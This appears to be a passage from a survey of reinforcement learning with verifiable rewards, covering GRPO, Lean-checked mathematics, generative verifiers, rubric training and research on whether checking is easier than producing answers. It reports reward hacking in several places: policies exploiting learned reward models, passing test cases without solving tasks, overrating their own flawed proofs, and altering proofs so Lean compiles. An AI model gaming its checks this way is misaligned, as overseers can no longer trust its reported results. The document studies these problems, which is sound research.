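The tests that removed the asymmetry do not fully distinguish between the explanations either. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so it would not disadvantage a policy that relies on particular words, and Razin and colleagues' account could also explain that result. The test with two-word summaries is more informative. Under Swamy and colleagues' account, a reward model should have little advantage on very short answers, whereas Razin and colleagues' theorem shows that it can have a large one even on single-token answers, if those tokens did not appear in training. The reward model added only 1.3 points,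 which supports Swamy and colleagues' account. But the test summaries probably used mostly words that had appeared in training, and the theorem does not cover those.

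## Rewards from automatic checks, trained verifiers and rubrics

A reward model fitted to people's choices is only an estimate of what they want. For some tasks, a developer can replace it with a program that checks each answer and supplies the reward, a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). RLVR has produced large gains in mathematics and programming, and researchers are now looking for similar gains on tasks that no program can check.

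### Exact checks

The simplest check compares a final answer with an answer key. For code, the developer can run the policy's program on test cases, and for a formal proof, a proof checker can go through every step. These checks always give the same verdict on the same answer, but they differ in which errors they catch. An answer key cannot catch faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Test cases catch only errors that appear on the inputs they cover, and a policy may learn to pass them without solving the task. A proof checker catches every faulty step unless it has a bug, but someone still has to state the theorem correctly.

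Someone also has to prepare the tests or answer key before training starts. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that such preparation can make a task much easier to check. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but with good test cases a computer can check any solution quickly. The preparation is worthwhile because the same tests or answer key can grade millions of attempts.

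### One training step with GRPO

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with exact checks. The developers started from a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it no demonstrations of reasoning. They rewarded correct answers to problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and gave a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

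The RL algorithm was *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a simpler version of PPO. It needs no value function, because it compares each answer with other answers to the same question. If the policy writes $G$ answers and they receive rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. Suppose that 4 of the 16 are right, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages change with the number of right answers:

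| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no effect | no effect |

GRPO then uses the same clipped objective as PPO, but gives every token in an answer the same advantage. A wrong step in an answer that ends correctly therefore becomes more probable along with the rest. The reward for formatting doesn't change the advantages when all 16 answers earn it, because it raises each answer's reward and the mean by the same amount.

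A rare success has a large effect, which helps the policy learn from questions at the limit of its ability. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the question because there is no difference to compare. Like STaR, the method only works on questions the policy already solves some of the time.

Each training step used 512 answers to 32 questions, so the policy wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. GRPO also includes a KL penalty, but DeepSeek set it low and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the policy move far from its starting point. There is less reason to limit that movement with an answer key than with a reward model, because an answer key stays reliable however much the policy changes.

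DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guess is right one time in a thousand, compared with one in five on the multiple-choice questions in STaR. Average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also grew much longer and came to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at other approaches, although nobody had demonstrated either.

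DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for these tasks. Its developers had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale RL, and retraining the reward models to keep up would have taken a lot of computing power.

### Mathematics checked in Lean

A proof checker can check a proof of an open problem even though nobody has an answer key. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how the checker Lean limits what mathematicians have to trust. A small program called the kernel does the essential checking, and people can export a proof and check it independently.

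On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial results for 372 problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

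The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean catching such errors, but a single error is weak evidence because more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code.

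A Lean proof is only as informative as the statement it proves. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, by which $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive whole numbers and $n$ is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is then false, because $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, but no proof of it can pass. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous for training, because it may have an easy proof, and a policy would earn its reward for finding it.

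About 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it would. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. The disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December has a similar limit. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof that one counterexample exists, while the manuscripts state that there are infinitely many.

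A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof beside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found this in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it succeeds if the result compiles, and it may change the argument to make it compile. The Lean proof still establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't show that the written argument is sound.

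Checking can also be demanding. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, but it compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the start-up Axiom that translates a problem into Lean and then searches for a proof. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate of them.

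In these examples, Lean checked finished work. Developers can also use its results as a reward during training, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement how it trained its model. The release therefore shows how useful exact checks are for sorting a model's output, but not how much they contributed to the model's ability.

### Verifiers that learn from outcomes or steps

When a model answers a new question, there is usually no answer key. In 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier to judge solutions to grade-school math word problems without one. A model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, the researchers marked each solution by its final answer, and the verifier learned to predict the mark. On new problems, the verifier picked the solution it rated most likely to be correct out of 100. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method did slightly better than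 a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

This is called *outcome supervision* because the labels depend only on the final answer. Like STaR's filter, it can reward bad reasoning. In *process supervision*, people label each step instead. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, collected about 800,000 such labels on solutions to competition problems. Their verifier scored a solution by the probability that every step was correct.

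The process-supervised verifier chose a correct answer for 78.2% of problems when selecting from 1,860 solutions to each. An outcome-supervised verifier did so for 72.4%, and taking the most common answer was right for 69.6%. The two verifiers were trained on different sets of solutions, so the type of supervision may not explain the whole difference. Process supervision still did better in smaller experiments that trained both verifiers on the same solutions.

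Labelling steps by hand is slow and requires people who can follow the mathematics. The verifiers also produced only numbers, so nobody could see why they had rejected a step.

### Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A *generative verifier* is a language model that writes an analysis of an answer before scoring it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used one in *DeepSeekMath-V2* to train a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language. These proofs have no final answer to compare with an answer key.

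Researchers gathered 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. They then trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and give it a score $s'$. The verifier's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ was the mathematicians' score.

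Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof 0 gets full reward even if the flaws it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a second model that checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They trained it on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average mark then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores remained as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier gave these marks, they partly measure how well the verifier had learned to get high marks from it.

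The policy that wrote the proofs started as a copy of the verifier. During training, it wrote a proof and then an analysis of its own proof, ending with a score. Provided both followed the required format, its reward was

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's own score, and $m$ is the mark for its analysis. If the analysis earns full marks, the rewards are:

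| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The policy gets the most reward for writing a good proof, but it also gets some for recognising a bad one. Shao and colleagues added the second reward because a policy trained without it tended to rate its own proofs as correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

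As the policy improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find. Song and colleagues' experiments showed that a fallible verifier can stop helping after a few rounds, and Shao and colleagues tried to prevent this by spending more computation on checking. For each new proof, the verifier writes many analyses, and the meta-verifier reviews every analysis that reports a flaw. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported flaws, the proof gets a 1. The verifier then trains on these labels. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

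Repeated checking helps when the verifier detects a flaw only some of the time. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that 64 analyses all miss it is $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%. But more analyses will not help if the verifier cannot detect the flaw at all. The policy and the verifier are versions of the same model, so they may well share blind spots.

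Mathematicians graded the final competition results, so they are better evidence than the verifier's scores. The system kept a pool of proofs for each problem, checked each one 64 times, and used the reported flaws to write better versions, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which is gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the flaws in its own proof.

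### Does learning to check help with solving?

DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write and check proofs in alternating stages. RL Tango, a method that Kaiwen Zha and colleagues published in 2025, trains a policy and a separate verifier together. The verifier comments on each step, but its reward depends only on whether its overall verdict is correct, so nobody has to label steps.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, asked whether training a model to solve problems makes it better at checking its own answers, and vice versa. They trained two versions of each of three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. Each batch of answers to be judged had equal numbers of right and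 wrong ones, and an answer key supplied the correct verdicts.

They then measured how well each version solved problems from six benchmarks, and how well it judged another model's solutions:

| | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving, after training to solve | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Solving, after training to judge | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Judging, before training | 45.6% | 59.8% | 64.5% |
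| Judging, after training to solve | 46.0% | 55.2% | 68.8% |
| Judging, after training to judge | 62.3% | 65.7% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and they wrote much shorter solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues concluded that learning to judge helps with solving, but not the reverse.

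The results for the two smaller models support this conclusion, but those for the largest do not. Training to solve improved the largest model's judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from training to judge. Some results also differ from the averages. On the 2025 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.1% after training to solve and 11.7% after training to judge.

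Judging may have been such good practice because the model often had to solve the problem again to reach a verdict. Chen and colleagues' notation suggests this, since the model sees a question and an answer when it judges, but not the reasoning behind the answer. Leike and colleagues described the same situation for bare yes-or-no answers. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that a model can learn to solve problems by practising a task that includes solving them, but it is weaker evidence about checking as a separate skill.

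Chen and colleagues also combined the two kinds of training, either by teaching a model to judge first or by alternating between judging and solving. Both combinations did better than training the model only to solve.

### Rubrics for tasks with no exact check

Every method described so far relies on an answer key, a formal proof or experts' scores. None of these is readily available for most writing, advice or conversation. For these tasks, DeepSeek used learned reward models to train *DeepSeek-R1*, the finished version of its reasoning model. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final RL stage, because the policy might exploit them if training went on longer.

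A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer, such as "the story has a clear plot". A language model can use it to score answers, and RL can use the score as a reward. Scoring against a rubric is more specific than asking whether an answer is good, but a policy can still raise its score without improving. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used a fixed rubric to train a model to write short stories. The score rose steadily to near its maximum, but the model's success against its untrained version stopped improving after a few hundred steps.

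The first experiment tested whether the models could judge stories better than they could write them. Each model wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair, and selected the story that won most often. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the selected stories better than ordinary ones. The advantage grew with the number of stories each model had to choose from, and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one.

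Their training method, Rubric Curriculum RL, changes the fixed-rubric approach by replacing scores with comparisons and introducing the criteria one at a time. The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the method doesn't need a stronger model, but people still have to write the rubric.

For each prompt, the policy writes 8 stories, and the judge compares every pair on each active criterion. A story's reward on a criterion is the share of the other 7 stories that it beats. The newest criterion counts for half of the total reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. Suppose three criteria are active, and a story beats 5 of the others on the newest criterion, 3 on the first and 4 on the second. Its reward is

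$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac37+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac47\approx 0.61.$$

The average reward in a group is always 0.5, however good the stories become. Once every story scores near the top of a fixed scale, the scores are no longer a useful signal, but pairwise comparisons still separate better stories from worse ones. However, 8 stories need 28 comparisons per criterion, and doubling the number of stories roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

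Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion at a time and found that performance on that criterion kept improving, while overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell. They therefore add a new criterion every 100 steps, before the policy over-optimises the last one.

They also tried each change separately to find out which one mattered. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model, with GPT-5.2 judging the stories. The untrained model's Elo rating is 1000, and the win rates are against that model. HealthBench grades answers to health questions against criteria that doctors helped write.

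| Training method | Creative Writing V3 (Elo) | FictionBench (win rate) | HealthBench (improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, scores | 1210 | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Whole rubric, comparisons | 1195 | 69.6% | not reported |
| One criterion at a time, scores | 1357 | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| One criterion at a time, comparisons | 1577 | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparisons produced most of the gain on FictionBench but added little on HealthBench, where most of the gain came from introducing criteria gradually. Motwani and colleagues suggest that this is because many health criteria are easy to check, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects. A judge can score these reliably without comparing answers, whereas the quality of a plot is hard to score.

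The order of the criteria seems to matter less than introducing them gradually. Three random orders gave win rates of 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% on FictionBench, all at least as good as the original order. Their results on Creative Writing V3 varied more, however.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model, and preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the stories improved, because the annotators played no part in training. The evidence that the method beats other kinds of rubric training is weaker because it comes from language models used as judges, and their results were not always consistent. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of comparisons but scored them lower on average than the untrained model's, at 40.0 compared with 40.8.

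### Verifier's law and its limits

Wei proposed a general rule, called *verifier's law*, which holds that AI is easier to train on a task the easier the task is to verify. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
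5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

A school mathematics problem with an answer key has the first four properties, and averaging over many problems partly makes up for lacking the fifth. Story writing lacks the first and fourth. Rubric training with comparisons supplies a ranking, but it cannot make readers agree on what makes a story good. Motwani and colleagues cite research in which even expert judges of creative writing agreed only moderately with one another.

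As evidence, Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all popular ones have the first four properties. But Wei adds that a benchmark without these properties is unlikely to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks, so they cannot show how much slower progress on those tasks has been.

The law also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. How many tasks this covers depends on what counts as solvable. Factorizations of very large numbers are easy to check but still impractical to find on ordinary computers. GRPO has a similar limitation, since even a perfect check provides no training signal until the policy succeeds at least once. OpenAI's model made progress on only 372 of about 4,000 open problems, even though computers can check proofs.

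A more practical objection is that progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to open-ended ones. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of language model use involves open-ended writing, advice or explanation. They also cite research showing that the gap between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks has widened as developers have scaled up RL on checkable tasks. There may still be some transfer, because the gap would also widen if performance on both improved, but faster on checkable tasks.

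DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a more direct test, because DeepSeek trained it only on checkable reasoning tasks. It did well on graduate-level science questions as well as mathematics and code, but the science questions also have definite answers. Its writing and answers to general questions remained limited, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. DeepSeek needed demonstrations and learned reward models to turn it into a useful assistant.

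Even within mathematics, training on one task can transfer only partly to another. Shao and colleagues report that models trained to get the right final answer still often write invalid proofs, and often accept proofs with obvious logical errors.

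## How much easier checking is, and where it is harder

Training by evaluation helps most on tasks where checking takes much less effort or skill than producing. Researchers have measured the difference in mathematics, factual recall, web search and programming, and their results vary widely. One reason is that "checking" covers three different problems. A judge may have to check an answer written to be easy to check. It may have to check any answer, including a wrong one that looks right. Or it may first have to work out what to check for.

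### The halting-program argument

In the blog post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, objects that the usual examples of easy checking, such as 3-SAT, come from NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The examples therefore show that checking is easier than producing among problems chosen for being easy to check, but not that it is easier in general.

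Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning they eventually finish running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. A checker can run the program and wait, but if it is still running after a year, the checker cannot tell whether it will ever stop.

A reply below the post compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A twelve-inch pile is easy to check, but a pile of 6.0000001 inches needs a very precise instrument, so the checker can send it back and ask for a taller one. A checker can likewise reject every program it can't follow. If it accepts only programs with no loops or recursive calls, it can apply the rule in seconds and will never accept a program that runs forever. It will reject many good programs, but an author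 who knows the rule can easily write one that passes. The counterexample therefore shows that nobody can check *every* program, but it doesn't show how hard it is to check a program written to be clear.

Another commenter's example uses semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes. Multiplying 83 by 97 produces one, 8,051. As far as anyone knows, a checker given only that number has to factor it to confirm that it is a semiprime. Whoever produced the number can avoid this problem by sending the factors too, the same remedy Leike and colleagues proposed for yes-or-no answers.

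For a question with only one right answer, checking can't be much harder than answering, because the checker could answer the question and compare. Checking can be much harder only when a task has many acceptable answers, such as writing a program that halts. The author can choose any program that halts, but the checker has to judge whichever program the author submits.

Sending unclear answers back works less well against an adversary, who will look for a bad answer that seems clear. Defenders of Wentworth's position in the thread say the difficulty comes from claims that must hold "for all" cases. A secure program has to resist every possible input, so an attacker needs to find only one that gets through. They add that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

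The other side answered that a flaw may be hard to find but is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. They cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople can recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. A third commenter noted that confirming flaws one at a time still never shows that none remain.

Someone also has to choose the property to check. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato argue that finding true assertions about a program is harder than checking assertions that somebody supplies.

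### What models gain by filtering their own answers

In 2024, Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap, which they defined as the gain from filtering, on models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. It did this by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", by writing out its reasons and then giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, or by comparing answers in a knockout tournament.

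On school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly all of these methods, even though they solved some of the problems. The smallest Qwen-2 was a partial exception, gaining 3.4 points in one set of results. When models wrote reasons and a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computing used in *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. The absolute gap was modest and did not grow steadily. Each of three methods, used alone, raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 by 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three raised it by 3.7 points.

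The researchers also had models check each other. The gap grew with the checker's size and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. When a smaller model checked a larger one, filtering did not always help.

Two other tasks gave more surprising results. The first was 288 sudoku puzzles on four-by-four grids. Checking a completed grid only means looking for repeated numbers, so complexity theory would predict a large gap. Filtering did raise the largest Qwen-2's score from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that this is because models see plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus in pretraining. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. Still, the experiment shows that a check that complexity theory counts as easy can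 be too hard for a particular model.

The other task was trivia. Models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 14% and 41% of the 3,610 questions correctly, and filtering changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The gains from repeated rounds of filtering and training also ran out at about the same rate in models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. A larger model started with a larger relative gap but did not keep it longer.

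### Facts at different stages of training

Davidson and colleagues found that checking facts was clearly easier for models than stating them, which seems to contradict the trivia result. They made up 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. They then tested whether each model could state the answer, accept the right answer and reject a wrong one.

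Every model learned to recognise a fact before it could state it. With more training the two abilities usually converged, although one small model kept a gap throughout. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original ones collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level.

They also changed the facts partway through training. The models switched to giving the new answer but accepted both it and the old one as correct. The training data included no statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real-world updates seldom include one either. Such a model would be a poor judge of whether an answer is up to date.

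Similar gaps appear in commercial models. When asked for the scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time, an average of 84%. These figures overstate the advantage of checking, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right but almost no basketball scores. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy, the model scores 0.68 for checking and about 0.50 for answering.

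The gap between answering and checking was smallest where a model had seen either a lot about a fact or almost nothing. Answering had largely caught up with checking for share prices, which many web pages record, but it had not fully caught up in any year for winning lottery numbers, which few pages record.

The two studies probably disagree about factual questions because Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidate answers, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge their own. A model that has learned something false will tend both to write it and to accept it when checking.

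How well a model checks answers also depends on which wrong answers it is shown. Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a particular place in the US charts in a given week. Models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same place a week earlier or later. A checker's accuracy on easily rejected answers is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on tempting ones.

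### Searching the web

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, measured effort by counting how often a model used its search tool. One of their questions asks for a video game from 1992 whose series meets several obscure conditions. To find it, a model may have to look through many games, but to check a proposed game it only has to look up each condition. These are the average numbers of searches on three benchmarks, first to find an answer and then to check one:

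| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 and 11.3 | 18.8 and 9.7 | 9.7 and 7.9 |
| K2 | 27.8 and 11.2 | 38.2 and 6.3 | 6.2 and 5.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 and 18.0 | 48.3 and 9.0 | 17.4 and 10.6 |

Finding an answer took from barely more searches than checking one to six times as many, depending on the case. The difference was generally larger on harder questions.

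A low count doesn't show that the check was any good, since a careless checker also stops early. Zeng and colleagues tested whether checking improved the final answers on 100 BrowseComp questions. Taking the most common of GLM-4.5's eight answers to each question gave 35.7% accuracy. Generating 24 more answers raised this to 40.8% and took about 560 extra searches per question. Having the model check the original eight answers instead raised it to 45% and took about 100 extra searches. With only 100 questions, the 4-point difference between the two methods could be chance, but the difference in the number of searches is large. K2 showed the same pattern.

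Checking the product of two large matrices can take far less computation than multiplying them, although Zeng and colleagues mention this as a task where checking takes about as much work as doing it. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check whether $C$ is the product of two $n\times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ without recomputing it. The checker picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether $A(Br)=Cr$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, compared with $n^3$ for the schoolbook method, and it catches a wrong product at least half the time. With $n=1{,}000$, ten tries take 30 million multiplications instead of a billion and miss an error less than once in a thousand times. The work needed to check an answer, like the work needed to produce one, depends on the best method anyone has found.

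### Steps of a mathematical proof

In mathematics, a single unjustified step can invalidate a proof. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find such steps in 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems. The solutions came from the leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4). Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps, and marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake or depended on an earlier mistake. They judged 58% of the steps correct.

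The researchers then had 29 models grade the same steps. They averaged each model's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps, so a model that approved every step would score 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 70.6%. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored 54.3%.

Weak checkers failed by approving nearly everything. The published scores imply that Llama 3.3 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 caught about 44%. One solution claimed that an equation held for all inputs but proved it for only one, and a fairly strong open model approved the step without mentioning the gap.

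Pandit and colleagues also had the three models grade their own solutions. For nearly every problem, the models graded a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right when solving it, which the researchers took as a sign that checking tends to be easier than solving. But this comparison sets a low bar. If 6 of the 10 steps in a solution are right, a checker that approves all 10 also grades 6 correctly. To beat the solver's score, a checker only has to catch more wrong steps than the number of right steps it rejects. The result therefore shows only that the models graded their own work better than they would have by approving every step.

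Other results suggest that checking well requires some ability to solve the problem. Models that were better at solving very hard problems were generally better checkers. Letting a model reason for longer also improved its checking, whereas a majority vote over 4 to 16 quick judgements from a smaller model barely helped. DeepSeekMath-V2 did benefit from checking the same proof many times, but it didn't decide by majority vote.

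In 2023, Peter West and colleagues argued that models may be better at producing work than at judging it, an idea they called the *generative AI paradox*. People usually have to understand a kind of work before they can produce it expertly, but a model trained to reproduce expert work might learn to produce it without that understanding. In their tests, text and image models often matched or beat people at producing outputs but did worse than people at choosing the right output or answering questions about it. The tests compared models with people, so they don't show that a model checks a given answer less accurately than it would produce one, but they do mean that a model's fluent output is poor evidence that it can judge other people's work.

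### Writing the check

In the cases so far, the checker has known what counts as a right answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model has to define what counts as right itself, as models now do when they write answer keys and software tests for training.

Their simplest experiment used lists of 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". A model either judged the words one at a time or listed all that fit. The researchers scored both with F1, which is twice the number of correctly chosen words divided by the sum of the number chosen and the number that fit. If five words fit and a model lists four, two of them correctly, its F1 is (2 × 2)/(4 + 5), or about 0.44.

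| Model | Listing the words | Judging each word |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The models could express the rule correctly. When asked for a short program that applied it, even the 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.999. The models had difficulty producing the whole list in one go, and reasoning step by step removed that difficulty.

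Software tests are not based on such a simple rule. For 164 programming problems, the researchers collected 1,560 correct programs and 904 incorrect ones. The Qwen2.5 models judged individual programs well, with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90. But when the same models wrote tests from the problem description, their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs. The tests rejected more than 90% of the incorrect programs, but they also rejected most of the correct ones.

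Reasoning helped less reliably here. On 80 of the problems, it raised the share of correct programs that Claude Opus 4.8's tests accepted from 49% to 79%. The share that GPT-5.1's tests accepted fell from 39% to 32%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The models chose good inputs to test but were bad at working out the right outputs. The researchers replaced the wrong expected outputs in a 14-billion-parameter model's tests with those of a program known to be correct. The share of test suites that accepted this program rose from 21% to 69%, and these suites still caught about 95% of incorrect programs. This repair only works if somebody already has a correct program, which may be what they are looking for on a new task.

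Omissions from an answer key are also hard to notice, because a reviewer has to think of the missing answer themselves instead of questioning one on the page. In another test, models reviewing a key found wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as wrongly omitted ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of work. An agent writes a checking program for a task, and the researchers run the program on right and wrong solutions that the agent has never seen.

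### Has checking become the harder part of programming?

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, argues that checking is becoming harder than producing for *coding agents*, models that edit and run software by themselves. These agents can now easily produce elaborate candidate programs, but it is harder to check reliably that a program does what its user wanted. The paper attributes this partly to people being unable to state everything they want in advance, so any test covers only part of it. A model in training also learns to exploit whatever the test leaves out.

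The evidence for the first reason is fairly strong. The Qwen team built training tasks from real software changes, using the developers' own tests as the check. Some task descriptions relied on private discussions the model could not see. Some tests checked features the description never mentioned, or required output containing the original developer's typos. Tasks that a model never solved were more often faulty in these ways, so a task can look hard because its check is wrong.

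The team had models score web pages against detailed checklists. The resulting ranking of eight models correlated with a ranking by people at between 0.81 and 0.91. But on individual pairs of pages, the scores agreed with people's verdicts only 34% to 41% of the time. Averaging over 671 tasks can hide many errors in single judgements, and these errors matter in RL because each judgement is used as a reward.

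Users know best what they wanted, but they seldom say when they got it. In more than 125,000 conversations between the company's engineers and a coding assistant, 3.5% of the engineers' replies after the opening request were approving, 20.0% were critical and the rest were neutral.

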